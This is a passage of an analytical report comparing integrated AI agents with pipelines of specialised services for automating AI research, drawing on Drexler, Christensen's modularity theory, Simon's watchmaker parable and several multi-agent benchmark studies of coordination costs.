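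Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". A robot arm moving at random, for example, will almost never grip an object, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Gwern's solution is for the agent to test its best attempt, learn from the result and try again. That works well for a robot arm, which can make many attempts in a day, but much less well when one attempt takes two months. Gwern also concedes that training such agents can take much more computation, but claims that they do better in the end and that their advantage probably grows as hardware and datasets do.

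Developers do not have to train agents on whole research programmes, however. They can train them on short research tasks that can be scored quickly and hope the skills carry over to longer ones. They can also start from a model that has learned from text. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler pointed out that language models had learned a great deal without taking any actions, which is some evidence against Gwern's view that systems learn best by acting.

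The argument from end-to-end training combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a system trained on its final result finds a better internal division of labour than people could design. This claim has strong support on tasks with quick feedback but little on research programmes. The second is that an agent loses less information between steps if it keeps its own history. This could be true even if nobody ever trained an agent on the outcome of a whole project, and it bears more directly on the speed of a research loop today.

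### Distinct parts, closely joined

Shah published part of an email exchange in which Drexler answered the case for integration. Drexler argued that whatever mechanism lets an opaque agent integrate its abilities should also work between services. Services could send one another lists of numbers that only they can interpret, instead of sentences. If two of them often worked on the same task, developers could train them together. The services would remain distinct but could be as closely integrated as the parts of a single agent.

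Drexler also repeated his doubt that anyone could train a broad set of skills as one task. He said end-to-end training had worked in narrow systems whose components formed a chain. He expected few direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, regardless of the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that the links seem sparse only because human minds are limited, but admitted he did not know how to argue for this. Another participant suggested training one network to play a Mario game and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthened the connections.

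A research loop is a chain of steps, though, and by Drexler's own account end-to-end training suits that kind of task, even if he is right about organic synthesis and Greek.

Another participant asked why anyone had to choose between the two designs. If a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation system all used the same language service, each could send its errors back to that service, which would use them to improve the representation all three share. Developers could train any part of a network of services this way, so designs could range from fully separate services to a system trained entirely end to end. Shah broadly agreed and said he rarely meant a strict dichotomy, but he worried that the shared representation would become more specialised to the services using it and harder for people to interpret. He had already told Drexler that closely integrated services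 would lose the safety advantages of CAIS, because it would be harder to work out what information each service did and did not have.

Training the services jointly would involve the same slow feedback as training a single agent. To learn what information to pass to one another, the five services of a research loop would need results from completed loops, which take fifteen hours or more each. Joint training would be easiest on loops that finish in minutes, where it would also be easiest to train one agent to do everything.

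## The view that the right structure changes as a technology matures

Shah expected structured systems to come first and integrated ones to overtake them as data and computing power grew. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, described the opposite order in industry. He argued that firms that design a whole product lead the market while the product falls short of what buyers need. Once it is good enough, firms that each supply one part win on speed, price and choice. He developed the idea in a 2002 paper with Matt Verlinden and George Westerman and in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) with Michael Raynor. Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reproduces a March 2004 talk in which he explained it at a conference on open-source software.

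If the same holds for AI research, Drexler and Ngo could each be right about a different period. Integrated agents would be faster while automated research is still poor, and pipelines would match or overtake them once agents do each step well enough. But Christensen's evidence comes from firms that sell products, and may not apply to AI systems that pass work to one another inside one laboratory.

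### Why fixed interfaces cost performance

Christensen began by observing that products usually improve faster each year than buyers learn to use the added performance. People typing on early personal computers often had to wait for the Intel 286 chip to catch up. By 2004, Intel's three-gigahertz chips were far faster than most office work required. Christensen also cited a Bell Labs researcher's finding that manufacturers fitted 60% more transistors on a given area of silicon each year, while circuit designers could use only 20% more. At those rates, the ratio of available transistors to usable ones grows by a third every year and roughly quadruples in five years.

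While a product is not good enough, its makers need all the performance they can get, and a standard interface stops them from changing the parts on both sides of it at once. In Christensen's account, this is why early computer makers had to "do everything in order to do anything". Suppose an AI laboratory has one service that runs experiments and another that analyses them, and the first reports only a final score and a training curve. If the main effect of a proposed change appears only when the model reads very long documents, the report will leave it out, and the analysis service may reject a good idea. An integrated agent could check the model's performance on long documents directly.

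Once buyers have more performance than they use, they stop paying extra for it and pay for speed and convenience instead. A maker can then give up some performance to use standard interfaces, which let it upgrade one part without redesigning the rest and pick the best supplier for each part.

The Christensen Institute's *What is Modularity Theory?* (2025) assesses interdependence one interface at a time, so a product can be interdependent at one interface and modular at another. *The Innovator's Solution* advises companies to integrate across the interfaces where performance is not yet good enough.

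Christensen added that one side of an interface has to adapt so that the other can perform as well as possible. Microsoft would not let an application maker change 25 lines of Windows to speed up its program, because the change might break something else, so the application had to adapt to Windows. People who build on Linux can change the operating system to suit the application. By this reasoning, a laboratory that most needs to choose better experiments would keep that judgement in one place and make the services that write code and run experiments adapt to it.

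### The computer industry

The computer industry is Christensen's main case. In its early years, he said, IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit, while its component suppliers made almost nothing. When personal computers arrived, Apple designed the Macintosh as a whole, and it rarely crashed and was easier to use than the IBM machines built from standard parts. Christensen called the IBM design prematurely modular. Later, machines built from standard parts became good enough, and Apple became a niche company.

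According to *Clockspeed-based Strategies for Supply Chain Design*, the IBM PC quickly moved the computer industry from firms that made everything to firms that each supplied one layer, such as chips, circuit boards or software. Profits moved to Intel and Microsoft, because IBM had left the processor to one and the operating system to the other, and those two parts now decided how good the machine was. A designer at Compaq whose boss wanted a better computer than Dell's could only buy better parts, which Dell could buy as well.

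The history fits Christensen's account less neatly than he suggested. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), a review of research on how the structure of organisations matches the structure of what they make, calls IBM's System/360 the first modular computer. IBM launched it in 1964 and continued to dominate the market for large computers for years. So an integrated firm can do very well with a modular product, and a laboratory with a modular training system could likewise give each project to one agent.

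In 2004, Christensen also forecast that mobile phones would become modular, with Motorola selling its chips and Nokia its operating system to a thousand Chinese assemblers. Many companies did build phones on one shared operating system, Google's Android. But in 2007 Apple released a phone whose hardware and software it had designed together, and made very large profits from it. A defender of Christensen can reply that phones stopped being good enough once people wanted to use them as computers. That may well be right, but it means nobody can tell how mature a product is without knowing what buyers will want next.

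### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the best-known reason why stable parts help. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first assembles groups of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the group he is working on.

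Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus completes a 1,000-part watch in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million, while Hora completes a group of ten parts in about nine attempts out of ten. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, written for a computing course at MIT, corrects the sum. Adding one part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to have all the earlier parts in place. If *S*(*k*) is the expected number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts, then

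*S*(*k*) = *T* + *T* × *S*(*k* − 1), which adds up to *S*(*k*) = (*T*ᵏ − 1)/*p*.

Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs 10.577 steps for each of his 111 assemblies, or 1,174 in total, so he is about 1,973 times as fast. Simon used the work lost per interruption when he should have used the work lost per assembly.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If it never rang, Tempus would finish first, because he needs only 1,000 steps, while Hora, who also has to join his groups together, needs 1,110. By the same formula, the two men are about level when the chance of an interruption is one in 5,000 per part. An AI agent that often loses track of its work is like a watchmaker with a busy phone, and it gains a lot from stable intermediate results. As agents become more reliable, the gain shrinks but the extra joining steps remain. On this arithmetic alone, better models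 would favour unbroken work, which is Shah's order and not Christensen's.

Hora, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable, makes every subassembly himself. His advantage comes from having stable stopping points, and an integrated agent that saves its work after each step has those too.

Simon applied the idea to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly would expect to need fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar would expect to need about 500. Research is similarly easy to divide when each step has its own signal of success, such as a test that reliably shows whether a script is correct. Often a step has no such signal. For instance, the best learning rate may depend on how many examples the model processes at once, so researchers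 can't choose the two settings separately.

Simon also described systems that can be only partly separated into independent parts, which he called *nearly decomposable*. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to do the same. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperature. AI research may have the same structure, with the steps of a loop corresponding to cubicles and whole projects to rooms.

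### What modules are worth

*Design Rules* (2000), by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, explains how a good division lets each team change its own part of a design without telling the others. As Colfer and Baldwin summarise the process, designers first find out which parts depend on which and why. They then remove some of the dependencies by setting design rules, which fix the architecture, the interfaces and the tests.

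Modularity lets a laboratory accept or reject each change separately. Suppose it tries a new mix of training data and a new learning-rate schedule, and each change is equally likely to add one point to the model's score or take one away. If the laboratory has to accept or reject both together, it gains two points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of half a point. If it can judge them separately, it gains an average of half a point from each, or one point in total. More generally, if the possible gains follow a bell curve and the parts are equal and independent, the expected gain rises with the square root of the number of parts, so four modules have twice the expected gain of one package.

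These options exist because parts of the training recipe can be changed separately, whether one agent tests both changes or two services test one each. Parallel copies of an integrated agent could use these options just as well. The option argument is therefore a good reason to make AI models modular, but a much weaker reason to divide the research loop among services.

Baldwin (2017) later modelled the two situations separately. Sequential processes with a bottleneck favour integration, hierarchy and direct authority. She uses this to explain the rise of large integrated corporations in the late nineteenth century. Platform systems, in which many modules attach to a common base, favour more options, more risk and modularity, which she uses to explain the change in the computer industry a century later.

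The research loop, with its ordered steps and long training run, looks like her first kind of process, while a programme of many independent experiments looks more like a platform. If the comparison holds, the same laboratory could have good reason to keep each loop whole and divide up the programme, however mature its technology.

### Dividing work in the wrong place

An organisation that suits today's design can make it harder to recognise the next one. Colfer and Baldwin describe a 1990 study by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark of companies that made photolithographic equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon. Some innovations in that industry changed how the components fitted together. Established firms, whose teams matched the old arrangement, lacked the skills to adopt these innovations and sometimes could not see their advantages. An AI research pipeline could have the same problem.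 If agents learned to adjust a training run while it was in progress, it would be better to analyse the run as it happened, but a pipeline with separate running and analysis services would still wait for the run to end.

A common mistake is to divide the work before anyone knows how the parts depend on each other. Chrysler once hired a supplier to develop windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee and gave it explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started again. The second attempt, with in-person meetings and daily phone calls, worked. Anthropic's remedy for its search agents was to give them longer briefs, but that would probably not have been enough here, since the supplier already had a detailed one.

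In 2004, Christensen used cars as one of his main examples, pointing out that Ford had sold off its parts business and that the supplier Dana had gone from making axles to making a complete rolling chassis. In 2016, Colfer and Baldwin reported that Ford had tried to hand suppliers the design and testing of whole modules, but had moved fast and failed. Hyundai had gone more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. They conclude that managers can't simply decide to make a product modular, because engineers have to find and resolve the dependencies first.

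Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal studied the same trade-off in a 2004 computer simulation. Designers who divided a system too coarsely searched too little and settled early on inferior designs. Dividing it too finely did more harm, and the system cycled without improving. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same problem could arise in AI research. A data service might change the mix of training text to suit the current learning rate while a tuning service changes the learning rate to suit the old mix, and the two could go on undoing each other's work for weeks.

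Saltzer offers several arguments against hierarchy, noting that Simon's paper has none. Dividing a system into parts may require more components or rule out a function that turns out to be necessary, and the correct division can be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible. Saltzer also asks whether the argument for hierarchy holds when technology changes fast, since Simon's hierarchies emerge from a long process of selection that new systems have not yet been through.

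### What 142 studies found

The *mirroring hypothesis* is the claim that people's working ties match the technical dependencies in their work. If Bob's task depends on Alice's and Carol's depends on neither, we should find Alice and Bob talking to each other, sharing an office or working for the same firm, and Carol working alone. Colfer and Baldwin collected 142 studies of such matches, 68 on how common they are and 74 on whether organisations that match do better.

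Among the 50 studies of the first kind that looked at firms, 70% found a strong match, 22% a partial one and 8% none. All seven that followed whole industries found that the product became more modular and the industry then broke up into specialists, which fits Christensen's account.

The evidence on performance is more mixed. Of 64 studies of firms, some counted in more than one category, 21 found that matched organisations did well, and 10 found that mismatched ones did badly, typically because they had divided the work too early. But 13 found mismatched organisations that did well, and 6 found matched ones that did badly. Twenty found success where firms knew more about their partners' work than their own tasks required. No study found such a firm doing badly, which Colfer and Baldwin attribute to researchers' habit of studying successful companies.

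That result is useful for AI research because it shows that broad knowledge helps even when the work itself is divided. A pipeline could imitate this breadth by giving every service the full project record. Each service would then have to read the record, which takes time, and the long context might make the service less accurate, as it did for the model in Anchan and Sen's bookkeeping test.

As with Hanson's comparison, firms keep closely related work in-house partly because suppliers have separate interests, so these studies may exaggerate how much AI services would gain from integration.

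Open collaborative projects, mostly in software, are probably a closer comparison. Of the 18 studies that looked for a match in these projects, 10 found none. In some programming contests, competitors could see and change each other's code, and the winning entry was made of intertwined code from dozens of people. In other projects, contributors hardly talked. They coordinated through the shared code by inspecting it, changing it, running it and reversing any change that caused trouble.

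This way of coordinating could make handoffs take much less effort, and AI services could use it easily. But it works best when people can quickly understand the shared object, test a change immediately and undo it easily. Editing a training script meets those conditions, but judging an idea by an eight-hour training run doesn't, because the test takes too long. A laboratory could get closer by testing most ideas on very small models.

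### Bicycles go the other way

The parts that drive a bicycle and change its gears went from modular to integrated during the 1980s. *The Power of Integrality* (Fixson and Park, 2007) covers six of them: shifters, derailleurs (which move the chain from one gear to another), freewheels, chains, hubs and brake levers. In the early 1980s, more than 50 firms made these parts, and over half made three or fewer of the six. Any firm's chain worked with any other firm's derailleur.

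Then the Japanese firm Shimano introduced a design whose parts worked properly only with each other. In its indexed gears, one click of the lever moved the chain by exactly one gear, which required closely matched components. By 1990, most of the specialists had gone, and Shimano had almost 60% of the market for road-bicycle parts and almost 80% for mountain-bike parts, with similar shares across all six components.

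Fixson and Park measured both the product and the industry at several dates to show that the product had changed first. For the product, they recorded which parts served which functions, how strongly the parts were connected, how hard they were to separate, and how many compatible alternatives existed on each side of a joint. They also collected data on prices and advertising to check for other explanations. Their careful study covers only one industry, so it can show that a return to integration is possible but not how common it is. Tsuchihashi applied Fixson's measure to bicycles in *Measurement of Product Architecture* and found it useful, but complained that it leaves out how the components depend on one another.

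Christensen could explain the bicycle case by saying that gear changing had never been good enough and that riders noticed once they tried something better. His advice to integrate wherever performance falls short would then still hold, but a product could move back to integration at any age. Fixson and Park also mention numerical controllers, which direct machine tools. These became more integrated for a few years after the microprocessor arrived in 1969, then started becoming more modular again. If each new generation of AI models has a similar effect, and a new one arrives every few months, research automation might never have time to settle into a modular structure.

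Fixson and Park argue that a firm's boundaries can cause such a redesign as well as result from it. A company that made only chains could hardly have invented Shimano's system. A service that has information only about its own step is in a similar position, so a laboratory that uses only pipelines might not discover that a more integrated method would be faster.

### Signs of each phase

Maturity is hard to judge from outside, but several of these cases suggest things to measure in automated research.

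| What to observe | While research is interdependent | Once research is modular |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model behind one step | Results get worse until developers adjust the other steps | Results hold or improve at once |
| The form of each handoff | Developers keep rewriting it | It lasts across projects and models |
| Tests of a single step | A pass says little about the final result | A pass predicts the final result |
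| Repeated training runs | Many follow from a misunderstanding between steps | Few do |
| Laboratories' main complaint | Wrong or useless conclusions | Delay and cost |

The swap test is probably the most informative, because it directly tests Christensen's idea of a modular product. A laboratory could replace the model in the analysis step, keep the other steps fixed, and compare the results over a few dozen loops. It should then do the same for each of the other steps, since the interfaces between them may be at different stages of maturity. The interface between coding and running already looks fairly modular, because a cluster can run a script from the code and settings alone, without the reasons behind them. The interface between analysis and the next idea looks much less modular.

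Some of this evidence comes from laboratories' own accounts of how they organise the work, but the existence of a pipeline is poor evidence that research is ready for one. In 1968, the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to design systems that copy their own lines of communication. A laboratory with separate data, training and evaluation teams may build a separate agent for each function just because its staff are already divided that way.

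Christensen's pattern is also harder to apply to AI research because he assumed that products eventually give buyers more than they can use. A laboratory that does research to improve its own models is its own customer, and it can use almost any improvement in the quality of that research, particularly if its competitors are improving too. It might also have more than enough skill at writing code but never enough at choosing experiments.

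The other difference concerns upgrades. In Christensen's cases, modular makers were fast because they could replace one part and leave the rest alone. An AI laboratory that releases a better general model can upgrade every step of an integrated agent at once by putting the new model in the same harness. That removes much of the speed advantage that modular makers had, unless specialised models stay well ahead of general ones on particular steps.

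### The questions in dispute

Drexler, Ngo and Christensen argue for three different answers to which structure is faster, and their reasons differ on a few points that someone could measure or at least estimate.

The three views differ on how much time splitting a research loop adds. Drexler's model requires the added time to be small, Ngo expects it to be large for the hardest work, and Christensen's view implies that it depends on how well people understand the interfaces between the parts. If the true figure is 2% or 3%, rather than the 17% or more in the invented loop, the whole debate matters fairly little for the speed of research.

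These accounts also differ on what happens to coordination costs as models improve. If Drexler is right about coordination, the cost of handoffs should shrink, whereas Ngo and Shah expect integrated systems to gain ground. In Christensen's pattern, the cost falls once people have learned which dependencies matter, which could happen quickly or not at all. The watchmaker parable adds a complication, because a more reliable agent has less need for the protection that dividing work provides, even if coordination costs have fallen.

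If coordination made every research loop in a takeoff take 17% longer, and each generation of models still needed as many loops, a year's progress would take about 14 months. The delay would be smaller if laboratories could run more loops at once.

The faster structure may not win. Standard personal computers outsold the Macintosh while they were still worse machines, and Shimano beat its rivals by giving up compatibility that customers had long enjoyed. An AI laboratory with twice its rivals' computing power could accept a 17% delay and still finish first, and a government could require the slower structure because its interfaces are easier for people to inspect.

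## What splitting a task costs AI agents in controlled tests

The 17% delay in the fifteen-hour loop came from invented figures. Several research groups have measured part of the real effect of splitting a task by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team. Most recorded how often each arrangement succeeded, but few recorded how long it took. A lower success rate still adds time, because someone has to repeat the failed work. If one agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and a team in 40%, the team needs twice as many attempts for each success, on average.

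### Six benchmarks and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of setup, model and benchmark.

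In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to one another.

A team usually does more computation than one agent, so it can score higher in a simple comparison without being better organised. To control for this, Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total reasoning allowance, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The single agent could therefore take more rounds than any one member of a team. The team results below are changes relative to the single agent's score.

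| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's research | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
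| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score on the researchers' scale of task complexity, yet teams did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft. In the finance tasks, one agent could read the regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and covered too few of them.

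In PlanCraft, a good single agent made an object in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents. Only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, because the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.

The loss of 39 to 70% on planning is therefore partly due to a bad split, since no sensible manager would divide a three-step job among three people. But the orchestrator in a centralised team is a language model that decides how to divide the work, so any loss from its bad splits is a real drawback of using one.

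The steps of a research loop come in order, as in PlanCraft, and a literature search resembles the finance tasks. But a step of a research loop takes hours, so messages between agents should take up a smaller share of the effort. The tests also put teams at a disadvantage by giving them the same total token allowance as a single agent. Four agents sharing 4,800 tokens equally have 1,200 each, and their messages use part of that. This limit matters less to a laboratory that cares mainly about speed, because it would let each service reason for as long as it needed.

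### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule to predict when a team helps. They found that the better a single agent did alone, the less adding more agents helped, and that adding them made results worse once the single agent solved about 45% of tasks. Their explanation is that a strong agent leaves few failures for the others to fix, while the overhead of coordinating stays the same.

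The figure comes from a regression. Leaving aside its smaller terms, the effect of adding agents in their equation is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Moving it to the ends of that interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

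The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that accounts for the dependence between results from the same benchmark, the term that produces the threshold was no longer significant. The single agent's score still predicted success in general. They cite this as confirmation of the threshold, but it means only that tasks hard for one agent are also hard for teams.

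The benchmark averages also include exceptions to the rule. A single agent solved 63% of the Workbench tasks, yet decentralised teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench it solved only 34%, but no kind of team gained more than 1.7%. The rule was right for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each result there comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Some of the pattern could be luck, because any team will look helpful if the single agent happens to do badly on its 20 tasks.

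The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right. It is plausible that stronger agents gain less from working with other agents, but the number 45 should not be the basis for planning a research programme.

### Errors with and without a checking step

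In independent teams, nobody catches a member's mistake before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that these teams amplify errors to 17.2 times the single agent's level, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where an orchestrator checks the results first.

These amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, using token counts from the agents' records. They do not count wrong answers. Across the six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. The other three kinds of team failed about as often as the single agent. The amplification figures did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

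The checking step did reduce some kinds of error. Agents sometimes fail to use a fact they have already established, a kind of loss that handoffs might cause. The rate of these omissions was 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. But more complex arrangements also introduced new errors. Agents misread messages or clashed over who was doing what at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

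The test did not include a single agent followed by an independent reviewer. A laboratory could add such a reviewer without splitting up the steps of the loop, so the benefit of a check is not by itself a reason to use a pipeline.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies fourteen kinds of failure and groups them into poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The people who sorted the failures agreed closely (a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a single agent can also misread its instructions or forget to test its work, so only the misalignment failures clearly come from splitting the task. The list is therefore more useful for repairing a team of agents than for deciding whether to split a task among them.

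### Equal budgets and the quarrel of June 2025

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled computation more narrowly, by fixing the number of tokens a system could use for thinking. They tested systems on questions that require linking several facts in a chain. Their main multi-agent design is close to a decomposed pipeline. A planner divides the question into ordered steps, workers complete one step each in sequence with equal shares of the token budget, and a final agent writes the answer.

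With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, and the pipeline answered 37.6%, a relative loss of less than 4%. Four other designs, including debates and parallel subtasks, did no better than the single agent on average. With only 100 tokens, the pipeline scored 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because models hardly reason on so small a budget. They report that the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best at every larger budget.

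They also found that equal budgets may not produce equal amounts of reasoning. The Gemini models tended to stop their visible reasoning well short of the limit in a single call, while a team making several calls produced more of it. A researcher who overlooked this would mistake the effect of the extra reasoning for an effect of teamwork.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent knows, and *M* a message written from *C*. Then *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does:

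*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

The proof is an imitation argument like Gwern's. An agent with the full context *C* could write the same message to itself and do whatever the receiver does with it, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the receiver's. For example, if a lowered learning rate explains half of all improved scores and the new idea explains the rest, an analyst who receives only the score is wrong about the cause half the time.

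The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has. Tran and Kiela point out that real models lose track of long or cluttered contexts, and that a well-designed team may then do better. This happened in Anchan and Sen's bookkeeping test, where the model did better from a note than from its full history. The theorem also covers only accuracy, not time.

In June 2025, Anthropic described its multi-agent system for literature search, and Cognition argued against multi-agent systems in Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. The two companies were writing about different work. Anthropic's subagents gathered information for a lead agent to combine, whereas Cognition's agents edit a single body of code, in which each change constrains the next. Tran and Kiela also read Anthropic's report as arguing that much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from extra computation.

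Both companies have since written more cautiously. Cognition now accepts some uses for a second agent, such as reviewing code, and mixes models from different developers. Anthropic has described more of the costs of coordination.

The value of mixing models remains doubtful. When Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web-search benchmark, the centralised ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Cognition's experience is with coding, and the company may have better reasons for assigning particular models to particular roles.

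### Agents that each hold part of the data

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further by requiring cooperation. They divided a dataset equally among the agents and asked a question about all of it. At the first of three levels, one agent can collect everyone's partial results, as in finding the largest number in a list. At the second, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours, as in computing running totals. At the third, any agent may need information from any other, as in sorting a list.

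The researchers compared each team with one agent that had all the data. They defined the *relative coordination cost* of a team of *k* agents as

1 − (success rate of *k* agents ÷ success rate of one agent).

For example, at the third level the open model gpt-oss-120b succeeded 80.0% of the time alone and 41.0% of the time as a pair, a relative drop of about 49% (1 − 41.0/80.0). The pair would need nearly twice as many attempts for each success.

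Pairs lost 15% at the first level and 31% at the second. Teams of fifty lost 46%, 80% and 100% at the three levels. The 100% loss was a drop from only 27% to zero, because the data grew with the team, and a single agent given fifty agents' worth of data at the third level succeeded just 27% of the time.

The agents communicated fairly well. Without instructions, they often settled on a sensible pattern, such as sending everything to one collector when the task was to find a maximum. They failed more often in using the information. In 37% of the analysed runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One did so after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In other runs, agents received all the data and then made a mistake in the final calculation.

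None of the three models tested communicated best through a shared file system. The agents evidently struggled to reason about what they found in the files, so a shared research log may not solve the problem of handoffs.

The split in this test is artificial, because a laboratory has no reason to hide most of the data from each of its services. The benchmark also requires every agent to reach the complete answer, whereas in a pipeline only the last service has to. All three models were open, and the detailed losses are for one that was not the strongest. The results for pairs are the most relevant to a research loop because a handoff involves two parties. On the same measure, the five 95% handoffs in the invented loop cause a 23% loss, which is between the losses for pairs at the first and second levels.

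### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already on the project have to train the new ones, some tasks cannot be divided, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight people have 28 possible lines of communication and 32 people have 496.

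In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 AI agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total token use rose throughout.

Wu and colleagues describe eight agents as the efficient size based on tokens per agent, which is a strange measure of efficiency. If one agent builds an application with 8,000 tokens and eight agents use 24,000 to build the same one, tokens per agent fall from 8,000 to 3,000 while the total triples. They also did not record how long the runs took or how good the results were. Every team started at full size, so the runs do not test Brooks's claim that adding people to a late project makes it later.

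Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns taken by a team of *n* agents is roughly 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724. By that formula, six agents take about 69 turns and ten take about 157, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Even if the agents split the turns equally and worked in parallel, each would need 11 or 12 turns in a team of six and almost 16 in a team of ten, so both teams would finish after the single agent. This is a simple form of Brooks's effect, in which adding workers delays the finish. However, the estimate is an extrapolation from averages over very different tasks, and it would not hold for work that divides as well as the finance questions did.

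Brooks's remedy was the surgical team, in which one expert designs and writes the important parts while everyone else supports that person. Wu and colleagues borrowed the name for a team built around a coordinator. They compared it with a single coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, on five web applications, using the same small model for both. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, but took an average of 214.5 seconds to Claude Code's 159.7.

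Most of the difference in time comes from one application, on which the team took more than twice as long. On the other four, it was about 6% slower. Five applications are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a well-structured team can match a single agent's quality with only a modest delay. Unlike Brooks's surgeon, who does the critical part personally, the team's coordinator hands out the work. An integrated agent that does the main work of a project itself and gives side tasks to helpers would be closer to Brooks's model.

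### The time it takes to merge

The clearest evidence on time comes from two agents working on the same software. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. Either a single agent writes both features, or two agents write one each and can message each other at any time.

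Pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often than single agents on average. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half the single agent's rate. Messages between the agents reduced conflicts between their changes but did not improve the success rate. Some messages arrived too late to be useful. Agents also promised to leave a piece of code alone and then changed it, or assumed that their partner's changes would fit without looking at them.

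The project's website (CooperBench, 2026) reports an unsigned rerun from May 2026 that used a newer model, apparently GPT-5.5, and also recorded times.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same, without a formal protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

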